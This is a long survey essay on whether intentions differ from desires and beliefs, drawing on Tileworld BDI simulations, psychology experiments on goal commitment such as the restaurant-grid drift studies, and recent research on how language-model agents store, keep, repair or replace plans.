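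A BDI agent would also have to know what it would do if it failed. For example, a robot might have to choose between two holes, each worth 10 points. It reaches hole A 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gets stuck. It reaches hole B half the time and otherwise ends up beside a third hole, also worth 10. If the robot considers only the path it hopes to follow, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5. If it also counts what it can do after a failure, B is worth 10, apart from a small delay. The optimal policy is to head for B. A BDI agent chooses B only if it considers more than the single path in its plan, and it must then replan whenever something knocks it off that path.

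Simari and Parsons also turn plans into policies. They give each step along a planned path a higher value than the one before it, such as 1, 2 and 3, so that an agent seeking higher values follows the path. They then use the equation for U to fill in values for the other states, so that an agent that strays will return to the path. They note that listing what the BDI agent would decide in every possible state would be an impractical alternative, because it would take at least as long as solving the MDP directly.

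Even so, a table that maps states of the grid to actions can't fully replace intentions. Simari and Parsons describe a policy made from an agent's current plans as a "snapshot", which may become out of date when the agent changes its intention. Suppose a bold agent has decided to go to the hole on its left, and a slightly nearer one then opens on its right. It keeps going left. If it had reached the same square without a plan and found the same holes, it would have gone right. The grid is identical in both cases, so no policy based only on the grid can produce both moves.

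A programmer can match them by adding the agent's current target to the state description. The policy table then lists "go left" for an agent whose target is on the left and "go right" for one without a target. But the table now contains a record of what the agent has settled on, as Boella's model did.

A defender of the desire-belief reduction can accept all this. Instead of recording a target, the programmer could give the agent a desire for each hole and add a large bonus to its desire for the chosen hole until the agent arrives or the hole vanishes. This agent would make the same moves and earn the same score. Whether the bonus is really a desire or just an intention under another name is the same question that arose with Ridge's account, and Tileworld scores are not evidence either way. The simulations do show that, in some worlds, an agent does better if something keeps it from reopening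 a settled question, whether that something is a desire or an intention.

### Complete plans and free perception

Unlike Nadia, who settled on the budget meeting before choosing a train, agents in the simplified Tileworld never adopt a partial plan. Simari and Parsons explain that these agents make correct and complete plans, each for reaching a single hole, and do not plan tours of several holes. An intention to reach a hole therefore leaves nothing to fill in later. It also cannot violate strong consistency, because the agent has only one target at a time and so has no other intentions for that one to fit with. The experiments test how long to keep a plan, which is only one part of Bratman's theory.

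Pollack's version comes closer, since its agent needs fuel, tiles and stockpiles, and these goals can conflict. But Pollack varied how strongly the agent filtered its options, not how much of a plan it settled in advance. A test of partial planning would have to compare agents that fix the details early with agents that leave them open, in a world where useful information arrives late.

The agents in the simplified world also know where every hole is at every moment, without spending any time looking. This matters for Kinny and Georgeff's most striking result, that their improved bold agent did best at every rate of change. It did so because it could ignore other options and still notice at once when its own target vanished. If checking the target took one step, an agent that checked before every move would need 16 steps to reach a hole 8 steps away, not counting planning time. It would be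 as slow as the cautious agent is when planning takes one step, and it would have to decide how often to check its target as well as how often to replan.

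## Experiments on how people commit to goals

Experimenters have to infer people's intentions from what they say and do, whereas a researcher using Tileworld can look in an agent's program to see which hole it is heading for.

### How people tell an intention from a wish

In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) propose that people distinguish someone's intentions from her desires by considering whether the attitude concerns her own action, whether she reached it by reasoning, and how committed she seems. They gave students sentences with a missing verb and asked them to choose from a list that included desire verbs, such as "want" and "hope", and the intention verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide".

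| What the sentence was about | Students who chose an intention verb |
|---|---|
| Someone else being back by midnight | 6% |
| The speaker being back by midnight | 82% |
| A woman moving to Europe some day, her childhood dream | 15% |
| A woman moving to Europe next year | 41% |
| A woman moving to Europe, who has already given notice | 84% |

Reasoning also affected which verb people chose. When a man's large donation to charity followed from his wish to look generous, 97 per cent chose an intention verb, compared with 43 per cent when he still knew little about charities.

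Some of the sentences differ in more than one way. Calling the move a childhood dream, for instance, almost states that it is a wish. But the overall pattern is clear, and it suggests that being settled on an action is part of the ordinary concept of intention as well as Bratman's. It doesn't show what intentions are made of, a question Malle and Knobe deliberately leave aside. People could distinguish intentions from desires even if intentions consisted of beliefs and desires, just as they distinguish ice from water although both are the same substance.

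### Plans that people make when asked

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intention beyond desire* that psychologists have usually studied intentions by telling people to form them. Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter, for example, asked people in early December which projects they wanted to finish over Christmas, and later checked whether they had. Those told to plan in more detail finished more often.

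Much of this research concerns *if-then plans*, which link an action to a situation, as in "If I have finished breakfast on Saturday, then I will start the report." In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans raised achievement by 0.65 standard deviations on average, a medium to large effect. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and again found benefits, small to moderate depending on the outcome.

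Two people who want to do the same thing can therefore differ in how likely they are to do it, because only one has planned when to act. This is good evidence that plans are useful, but it hardly counts against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, because Sinhababu's definition of intention already links a behaviour to a situation in this way. The studies also do not show whether people commit themselves when nobody asks them to.

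### A drift towards the other restaurant

Cheng and colleagues used a game modelled on Buridan's ass to study how people commit to goals. Fifty students steered a hungry figure around a 15 × 15 grid with two equally distant restaurants. They had to reach either one in as few steps as possible. The students were told that at each step there was a 10 per cent chance the figure would drift at random to a neighbouring square, but the instructions didn't mention intention or commitment.

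In the tenth and last round, the drift was not random. The program waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, and then pushed the figure the opposite way. If both restaurants were 8 steps away, this is what happened:

| Position of the figure | Steps to restaurant A | Steps to restaurant B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the player moves towards A | 8 | 8 |
| Where the move should have led | 7 | 9 |
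| Where the drift puts the figure | 9 | 7 |

After the drift, going on to A takes two more steps than switching to B, yet 35 of the 50 players still went on to the restaurant they had first headed for. Cheng and colleagues also ran an MDP model 50 times on the same task, and it never continued to its first restaurant. In a questionnaire afterwards, no player reported suspecting that the drift was staged.

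A few of the random drifts in earlier rounds had similar effects. When a drift left the restaurants equally far away, players kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, while the model did so in 26 of 52. When one left the original restaurant further away, players kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the model in none of 10.

Players who took longer to reveal a destination were more likely to stick to it, and each extra step raised the odds by about 22 per cent. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that longer deliberation produces stronger commitment. But players who revealed their destination late also had fewer steps left in which another drift could give them a reason to switch.

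The difference between the players and the model is large, but the mistake added only two key presses. A mild reluctance to change course would be enough to explain the difference.

### Crossroads and dots

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues looked for *self-binding*, which they compare to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Twenty students came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. Both paths were equally short, so the MDP model had no preference. The students' preference depended on how far they had walked before they reached the crossroads:

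| Steps before the crossroads | Chose the path to a single restaurant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures are not reliably different from 50 per cent. In a final round, a staged drift moved the students back to a point equally far from both restaurants. 19 of the 20 students went on to the restaurant they had first headed for, while the model did so in 11 of 20 runs.

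Cheng and colleagues repeated the crossroads test online with 61 people. After four steps, 64 per cent chose the path to a single restaurant. With no steps before the crossroads, only 34 per cent did, which this time was reliably below half. For a comparison group, they left the barriers in place but moved the restaurants slightly, so that both restaurants could be reached by either path. The preference disappeared, and the corresponding figures were 48 and 45 per cent. People were therefore responding to where the paths led and not just to the layout of the barriers.

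Self-binding involves more than persistence. A player who had picked a restaurant and only persisted would have no reason to avoid the open path, which was just as quick. The players seem to have kept their options open until they decided, and then preferred to close them off.

The last experiment tested for what Cheng and colleagues call a *temporal leap*, in which people settle on their next goal before they reach the present one. Twenty students played a game like Pac-Man with two dots always on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared elsewhere. When the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for a new dot. They chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but the new dot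 only 4 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the old one.

This effect is smaller than the other two and has a simpler explanation. Players had been looking at the old dot for longer and already knew where it was, which could explain the faster start and perhaps some of the preference.

### Playing beside someone else

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the staged drift in four separate experiments with 50 people each:

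| Who else was there | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% |
| A supposed second player, in fact a program | 88% |
| A real second player | 92% |
| Someone sitting behind the player, reading a book | 86% |

The two highest figures may not measure commitment alone. The second player, a program, moved around the same grid, and people tended to avoid its restaurant although the instructions said it made no difference. They ended up at a different restaurant in 70 per cent of rounds. A player who chose A because the program was heading for B still had that reason to avoid B after the drift.

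The result with the person reading a book is the most informative, because the reader was not heading for either restaurant. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, since 70 per cent of people persisted when playing alone in the 2023 experiment. But it is still clear when the two solo groups are combined, with 63 of 100 people persisting alone and 43 of 50 beside the reader. Distraction is an unlikely cause, because in the rounds with random drifts players averaged 0.53 unnecessary steps beside the reader and 0.51 alone.

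### The imagined observer

Bratman holds that intentions help people to predict one another. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people carry this habit into tasks they do alone, and act as if somebody were trying to read their intentions. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, turned the idea into a working model of the crossroads task:

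1. At first the model values both restaurants equally and chooses moves by their expected reward.
2. An imagined observer watches the moves and calculates how probable each restaurant is as the destination.
3. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08 (0.55 and 0.45, for example), the model commits to a restaurant, which it draws at random with those probabilities.
4. From then on it ignores the reward for the other restaurant, and it receives an extra reward for moving to squares that make its destination clear.

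The reward after it commits to restaurant A is:

Reward = reward for reaching A + α × clarity

Clarity of a square = P(square if heading for A) ÷ [P(square if heading for A) + P(square if heading for B)]

Suppose someone heading for A would move to a certain square with probability 0.4, and someone heading for B with probability 0.1. The clarity of that square is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A square that both would be equally likely to choose has a clarity of 0.5. The parameter α sets how much weight clarity has in the model, and a value of 5.5 fitted people's choices best. At that value, the model's moves began to favour the path to a single restaurant after about as many steps as people's did. The model also kept to its original restaurant after 90 per cent of staged drifts, compared with 95 per cent for people.

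The destination is easier to guess from a person's route than from a pure reward-maximiser's. Sixty volunteers watched recorded routes and guessed which restaurant each one led to. After eight steps, they gave the correct restaurant an average probability of 0.73 for people's routes, 0.75 for the imagined-observer model's and 0.66 for those of the reward-maximiser, which never committed to a goal.

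That doesn't show that people *try* to be readable. Anyone who settles on a destination early and avoids distractions will be easy to read, whatever her reasons. The hypothesis also suggests that a real observer should make people reveal their destination sooner. A conference abstract by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect, but the full study found no difference in timing between people who played alone and those who played beside the reader. The two groups differed instead in how willing they were to switch afterwards. A reluctance to be seen wavering would explain this better than a wish to be understood from the start. The model also fails to match people's behavior at the first crossroads, where it is indifferent because it has not yet committed, whereas people in the online experiment preferred to keep both restaurants within reach.

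A defender of the desire-belief reduction could argue that this model's intention may be just a desire for A together with a desire to be readable, since after committing the model again maximises reward, with one reward removed and another added. But the model also has to store the result of step 3, which determines whose reward it ignores. As with Boella's robots, this record serves many of the functions of an intention.

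### When children begin to commit

If people learn commitment from dealing with others, children should commit to shared goals before they commit to private ones. Some evidence supports this. According to Cheng and colleagues, children as young as three can form joint commitments, and toddlers working with a partner often keep helping after receiving their own reward.

In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied five- and six-year-olds in tasks that required a series of decisions. Only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans. Across both ages, children who showed more of this commitment also tended to be better at directing their attention in advance (a correlation of 0.40). The study included only 50 children from one Chinese city, so the exact age at which children begin to commit to partial plans is uncertain.

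Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found something similar to persistence in younger children in 2022. As Cheng and colleagues describe the study, children aged four to six and adults saw cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and chose one. When the chosen deed turned out to be more demanding than the other, most people in both age groups still stuck to it. This need not conflict with the study by Zhai and colleagues, since keeping to a goal one has just chosen may be easier than settling on a later goal while still pursuing the present one.

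### Progress that makes a goal attractive

People may also persist because progress makes a goal seem more valuable. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, asked people to collect sets of cat, hat and car tokens. In most versions, each set had seven tokens and earned 10 points when complete. Each round, players chose which kind to try for. One kind was much easier to get than the others, and the easy kind changed every 30 rounds. Players kept their incomplete sets throughout the game, so they lost nothing by switching.

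Suppose a player has nearly completed a set of cats when hats become the easy kind:

| | Cats | Hats |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens collected | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Chance of a token at each try | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tries needed on average | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 |
| Momentum | 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11 |

She should collect hats, because she will probably complete that set sooner, and the cats will still be there later. But when the fullest set was not the easiest kind to collect, players more often chose the fullest set. Telling them the probabilities, but not which kind was easy, weakened this tendency without removing it.

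Aenugu and O'Doherty explain it by *momentum*, which they define as progress so far multiplied by the current rate of progress. In the example, cats have more momentum even though hats are the better choice. A model based on momentum fitted players' choices better than models based only on future prospects, or on future prospects combined with past progress. All the models included a cost of switching and a tendency to repeat choices, so those two factors alone do not explain the result.

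Another experiment used sets of 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Someone with 2 of 4 cats and 6 of 8 cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but already has half of the cats and three quarters of the cars. The momentum model, which uses the fraction completed, again fitted best.

Momentum is a way of valuing goals, and nothing in the model represents being settled on one. Players often left the fullest set and later came back to it, which looks more like lasting attraction than a settled decision. But when players said which set they were pursuing, their next choice matched their answer only 73 to 80 per cent of the time, so some may have kept their aim while briefly trying something else, as Nadia might look at a map of the Pyrenees without giving up Lisbon. The comparison did not include a model in which players commit to completing a set and then stop comparing it with the others. It therefore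 shows that value can explain much of this persistence, but does not rule out a role for commitment.

In simulations where the chances changed gradually, relying on momentum did almost as well as looking ahead and needed less calculation. It did worse when the chances changed suddenly, as they did in the game.

Attention may also help people stick to their goals. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) scanned 30 people and tested 26 patients with brain damage. (This is Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) Participants repeatedly chose whether to continue with a goal or give up their progress for something better. Holton and colleagues argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, drives commitment, and link this to changes in what people pay attention to. If attention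 narrows around a chosen goal, people may persist because they hardly notice the alternatives. That resembles Bratman's filter, but it also fits Sinhababu's view of how desires direct attention.

### Which explanation fits the restaurant game

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct mental state beyond desire. However, the MDP model they use for comparison is very simple. It is rewarded only for reaching a restaurant quickly, and it keeps no record of where it was going. Richer models of desire could add a penalty for replanning, a bias towards sunk costs or progress, or a preference for consistency.

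The effort of replanning explains much of the persistence. If changing course takes more effort than two key presses, a sensible player will carry on. Taking a path that leads to only one restaurant might also save her from thinking about the other. But planning a route across an empty grid and choosing between two kittens both take very little thought, and someone reading a book nearby doesn't make planning harder. Cheng and colleagues add that saving effort does not easily explain why people with no time to decide preferred the open path, though they may have wanted to put off the effort of choosing.

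Sunk costs and momentum do not explain players' choices in the restaurant game well. Until a player revealed her destination, her steps had brought her equally close to both restaurants. She then made a single move towards one of them, but the drift undid it, and by then she had made more progress towards the other restaurant. In the dot game, the player had just passed over the old dot for another. These biases may be strong in longer projects, but they cannot be the main reason why 35 of 50 people carried on.

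A liking for consistency explains the behavior better. People who want to finish what they have started would persist after a drift, and they might care more about this when someone else is in the room. But they could be just as consistent on the open path, so they would have no reason to avoid it unless they worried about changing their minds. They would also need a record of which restaurant they had chosen, as in the imagined-observer model.

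Some players may not have noticed that the other restaurant was now nearer. Players in the dot game usually went for the nearer dot, so they could judge distances, but a difference of two steps is easy to miss just after a drift.

Cheng and colleagues propose testing whether commitment changes with the amount of calculation the task requires. A simple version would show players the shortest route to each restaurant, with the number of steps, as soon as the drift happened. If most players still went on to their original restaurant, the reason could not be the effort of planning a new route or a failure to notice the difference in length. The program could also make the opening moves for half of the players before handing over control. Those players would have been travelling towards a restaurant without having decided on it. If they switched more readily than the others, deciding must matter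 as well as moving.

To test whether people weigh the alternative or ignore it, experimenters could gradually raise the reward at the other restaurant and track where players look. If players simply add a bonus to the value of the restaurant they chose, they should keep checking the other reward and switch when it exceeds that total. If their intention stops them from reconsidering, they should seldom look, and should miss increases that would easily have persuaded them at the start. Ridge could still attribute their not looking to a strong desire not to deliberate further.

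## What working systems show, from fault diagnosis to language-model agents

By the late 1980s, engineers were building separate stores of intentions into working systems. One project used the Procedural Reasoning System, which picks ready-made plans from a library, to diagnose faults in the small jets that turn the space shuttle in orbit. The builders wrote NASA's malfunction procedures into the library and ran the system against a simulation of the jets. In the 1990s, the institute where Rao and Georgeff worked built OASIS, an air-traffic system tried at Sydney airport. It gave each arriving aircraft its own agent, while other agents worked out the landing order and modelled the wind. Up to 80 agents ran at once. The trials ran alongside the controllers' normal work and showed that such a design could keep up with events, but they did not include a controlled comparison with a system that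 had no intentions.

To make these systems fast enough, the builders dropped much of the theory. An intention was a stack of partly completed plans. The agents deliberated mostly by choosing a plan that fitted the situation, without proving theorems in a BDI logic or comparing every option by expected utility. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, note that most BDI systems still use plans that people prepared in advance.

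### A plan kept as text

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and it can write a plan for a situation that nobody prepared for. An agent built on one is a program that calls the model repeatedly. At each step, the program sends the model instructions, a record of recent events and the latest observation, then carries out the action the model writes in reply. The model usually stays the same between calls, so a decision lasts only if the program stores it and sends it to the model again.

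*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that keep one plan at a time. When the model writes a new plan, the program adds it to the text the model reads at later steps and deletes the previous one. If the model writes only an action, the old plan stays. The model therefore keeps its plan by default, but it may follow the plan, ignore it or write another. The Procedural Reasoning System, by contrast, works through its plan step by step.

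### How often to write a new plan

Paglieri and colleagues start from a comparison much like Russell and Wefald's. The agent should write a new plan only if

expected reward with the new plan − expected reward with the old plan > cost of writing + cost of delay + cost of instability

Instability here means the harm done by erratic changes of plan. Delay carries no penalty in the experiments, because the games don't advance until the agent moves.

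In one game, Crafter, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters in a world modelled on Minecraft. In the other, it searches a network of points for a target but can see only the part of the network around itself. Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, without extra training. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to choose when to plan. Its Crafter results appear below with the larger model's results. A token is a word or part of a word.

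| Agent | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small, trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" did not work, because models tended to plan either always or never. The small model therefore began by imitating 1,024 games in which the large one had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained in Crafter, receiving rewards for doing well. Without the imitation stage, a small model that could choose when to plan scored 0.210, less than the 0.274 scored by one that never planned.

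The trained agent clearly did better when it could plan than when it couldn't. Its narrow lead over the agent that planned every four steps is weaker evidence, because the two agents differed in size and training. A fair test would require training the small model to plan at fixed intervals too. The best interval also varies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. All of these models were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so the same intervals are unlikely to be best for newer models.

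More surprisingly, planning at every step hurt performance even though the environment did not change while the agent thought. In Tileworld, cautious agents did worse because planning used up time. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often and reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Paglieri and colleagues think that it kept changing its plans, though they add that long stretches of reasoning may also have distracted it. If the first explanation is right, an agent whose deliberation is unreliable has a reason to leave questions settled even when it has plenty of time, because each time it reopens a question it may replace a good answer with a worse one.

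### Planning past what the agent can see

The Tileworld experiments did not test partial plans, but *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. In its Coin Collector game, an agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route, and replans only when the game rejects a move. A "conservative" agent makes a partial plan that goes only as far as it can see, carries it out, and then plans the next part.

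Huang and colleagues gave some agents statistics about the maps, such as that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83 per cent of them. They also tried two hybrids. The fixed hybrid starts with complete routes and switches to short ones after a set number of failures, while the free hybrid lets the model choose. Each strategy faced 100 problems, and Gemini-3-Flash had these results:

| Strategy | Has the statistics? | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
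|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Aggressive | No | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Aggressive | Yes | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Fixed hybrid | Yes | 100% | 1.09 | 2.90 |
| Free hybrid | Yes | 100% | 1.47 | 2.47 |

All the strategies solved almost every problem, but they differed in how many calls they made and how many failures they had. Without the statistics, planning the whole route saved less than one call per problem and added more than two failures. With the statistics, it saved nearly two calls. The fixed hybrid saved fewer calls than that but had fewer failures, while the free hybrid behaved almost exactly like the aggressive agent. Two other models, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, showed the same broad pattern.

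The comparison somewhat favours the aggressive agents, because the conservative ones never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues count any reliance on unseen facts as commitment, so they withheld them. But a conservative agent could have used the statistics only to decide which door to try first, and might then have needed fewer calls while still failing rarely. The statistics were also perfectly accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems.

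They describe the choice between short and long plans as one between safety and efficiency, but a rejected move in this game leaves the agent where it was. They recommend short plans for laboratory procedures, where a wrong step could ruin a sample, and long plans for browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click.

Short plans were not always safer. In another version, the model described the problem in a formal language and a conventional planning program worked out the plan. DeepSeek-Flash solved 75 per cent of a set of household tasks this way with complete plans and 63 per cent with short ones. The short plans led to slightly more failures, 11.6 per task against 10.7, and took twice as many calls. These tasks were hard to describe formally, and a short plan based on a wrong description is no safer than a complete one.

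### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

When a plan breaks partway through, an agent can also mend it, keeping the parts that still work. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for choosing among the three responses from their values:

Repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n

Replan = V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n

Abandon = W

The terms are:

- *V* is the value of completing the best plan now available, and *W* is the value of giving up, perhaps by handing the task to a person.
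- *n* is the number of actions left in the old plan, and *d* is the share of them that are broken or depend on a broken one.
- Δ(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one.
- *c_R*(*d*) and *c_P* are the costs of working out a repair and a new plan.
- δ_R(*d*) and δ_P measure how much of the plan each response changes, per action.
- σ is the cost of each change to people or other agents who were relying on the old plan.

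Suppose a travel assistant has 30 actions left, and a cancelled flight spoils 6 of them, so *d* is 0.2. With Tewari's illustrative figures, *V* is 40, *W* is 20 and σ is 0.25. A new plan costs 3 to work out and makes 24 changes, so replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 6 = 31. A repair loses 0.7 in quality, costs 0.9 to work out and makes 1.5 changes, so it is worth about 40 − 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 38. The assistant should repair the plan. The same formulas give these values for heavier damage, and for a case in which nobody relies on the plan:

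| Actions spoiled | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 38.0 | 31.0 | 38.4 | 37.0 |
| 15 of 30 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 34.6 | 37.0 |
| 24 of 30 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 37.0 |

With σ at 0.25, the assistant should switch from repairing to replanning once more than about 65 per cent of the plan is damaged. If nobody relies on the plan, it should switch at about 32 per cent. It should abandon the trip only if giving up is worth more than either repairing or replanning.

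The damage depends on what breaks and on how the plan's actions depend on one another. If each of the 30 actions depends on the one before, breaking one at random spoils 15.5 actions on average, including the broken one. If no action depends on another, only the broken one is spoiled. A plan made of independent sequences of actions is therefore easier to keep.

Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. Because every revision carries a penalty, the agent should sometimes keep a plan it would not choose if starting afresh, as Bratman's theatregoer did. Each repair also adds "patch debt", an assumed ongoing penalty for working with a much-repaired plan. If this debt grows large enough, the agent should start from scratch.

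Tewari concludes that as planning comes to take almost no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others rely on it. This supports Bratman's claim that plans would be useful for coordination even without limits on thinking time. But the result assumes that a new plan is always the best available. That was not guaranteed for the agents that planned at every step in Crafter, so they had a reason to keep their plans even though nobody else relied on them. An appendix to the model allows replanning to fail, which makes keeping the old plan more attractive.

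The evidence for the rule is still thin. Tewari evaluated the basic model about 1.6 million times by computer and found no exceptions to the results, but these checks test the mathematics, not an agent. The model also broadly agrees with two earlier experiments. In one, a 2026 comparison of travel-planning agents, repair kept 86 to 92 per cent of an itinerary and replanning kept 57 to 65 per cent. Replanning succeeded more often than repair only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model did the planning. Tewari did not fit the model to these data, and nobody has yet reported running an agent that follows the rule.

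### Three roles of an intention

Bratman's account suggests asking whether a plan stored as text leads the agent to look for ways to carry it out, keeps conflicting options out of deliberation, and survives small changes in circumstances.

The best evidence on means comes from a trial in which people wrote the agent's plans. Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent followed these plans more reliably than versions that had not been trained with rewards. When a person told it to find iron, place a table and a furnace close together, and make a pickaxe, it went on to collect a diamond, which no agent had managed alone. It succeeded after about 20 attempts. Changing the plan's text therefore changed what the agent did, so the plan did not merely describe actions the agent would have taken anyway. The agent was worse at working out means for itself. In one game it planned to make an item but failed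 because it had not checked that it could reach a furnace. A person who intended to make the item, knew that she needed a furnace and made no provision for one would violate means-end coherence.

There is much less evidence that such plans exclude options. The plan is only one part of the model's input, and no separate filter removes actions that conflict with the plan. Agiollo and Omicini found the same gap when they surveyed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents with similar parts. Machine learning was used for planning in 62 papers, but to filter intentions in only 3 and to generate options in none. The counts are rough because the search covered only the first five pages of results for each query, but the imbalance is large. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that designers hesitate to trust learned components with steps that need checking.

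Some of the systems Agiollo and Omicini describe combine the two traditions. In one, a language model turns a person's request into a goal, and a conventional BDI agent then finds a plan for it. Another keeps its beliefs, plans and intentions as ordinary sentences and uses neural networks to choose among them. Agiollo and Omicini worry about the many newer designs that don't combine the traditions. They call this trend "eliminativism" because it treats beliefs, desires and intentions as ideas engineers no longer need, and they argue that it makes agents harder to design and check.

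Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, would put the missing controls outside the model. The model drafts a plan, and an "adoption filter" decides whether the plan becomes an intention. A monitor watches for changes that undermine the intention, and a separate policy determines when to reconsider it. If a vehicle's battery overheats, for example, the model might propose reducing power. Other parts of the system would check that the command is permitted and simulate its effects before sending it. This restores much of the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, but Nowaczyk's filter mostly checks whether a plan is feasible and follows safety rules, whereas theirs checks whether an option is compatible with the agent's other plans. Nowaczyk argues for the design but does not compare its performance with that of an agent without these controls.

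The results on stability are mixed. With practice, Paglieri and colleagues' agent wrote new plans less often. Another language model judged how its plans ended. The practised agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41 per cent for reasons the judge accepted, such as the arrival of a monster. For the agent that had only imitated examples, the figures were 16 and 35 per cent. About two in five of the practised agent's plans fell into neither group. The true share may be higher, because the judge also had to accept a new plan whenever the old one was complete, so some plans may be counted in both groups. The agent had become better at telling when to reconsider, but it was still only weakly committed to many of its plans.

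### Whether such agents intend anything

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some agents built on language models have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent keeps its observations, goals and daily plans in a file of ordinary sentences. One agent starts with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invites the other residents, asks them what they would like to do, and uses their answers in its plans.

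On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett held in different forms, an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party-planner has beliefs and desires on both views. Without the goal of a party, it would be hard to explain why the agent had all those conversations.

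Other theories tie belief or desire to consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, if the party-planner has no such experiences, it is at best a borderline believer. Some philosophers hold that to desire that something be true is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true, in which case an agent that feels nothing desires nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not involve consciousness. They suggest that we could tell that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether the aliens were conscious.

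Even if they are right, the party-planner might have beliefs and desires without having intentions. Someone who reduces intention to belief and desire would ask whether the two are related in the right way. On Sinhababu's account, for example, the agent's desire for a party must be disposed to cause the right behaviour when the time comes. Bratman would ask whether the agent's plans function as intentions. Calling a file "plans" settles neither question. A sceptic can point out that a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about plans whether or not those sentences control anything.

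Behavioural tests can answer part of the sceptic's objection. Experimenters can change the stored plan and see whether the agent's actions change with it, as they did when people wrote plans for the agent in Crafter. They could also offer the agent and a copy without a plan a slightly better option that conflicts with the agent's plan, and see whether only the copy considers it. If the agent with a plan kept looking for ways to carry it out, ignored small temptations and reconsidered when something important changed, it would have a state that played the role of an intention.

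An agent that writes no plan may still have an intention. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their agent for every token of planning, it planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had learned to do some planning inside the network. It may equally have learned good habits that need no plan. The score is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the network for something that lasts from step to step, and test whether altering it changes the agent's later choices.

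We cannot determine from behaviour alone whether intending requires consciousness, because two philosophers could agree about everything the party-planner does and still disagree about that. We also cannot determine whether the state that guides the agent is a separate intention or a suitable arrangement of desires and beliefs. It is also unclear what would have the intention. The model writes the plan, but the surrounding program stores it and retrieves it at the next step, so the whole system seems to be the best candidate.
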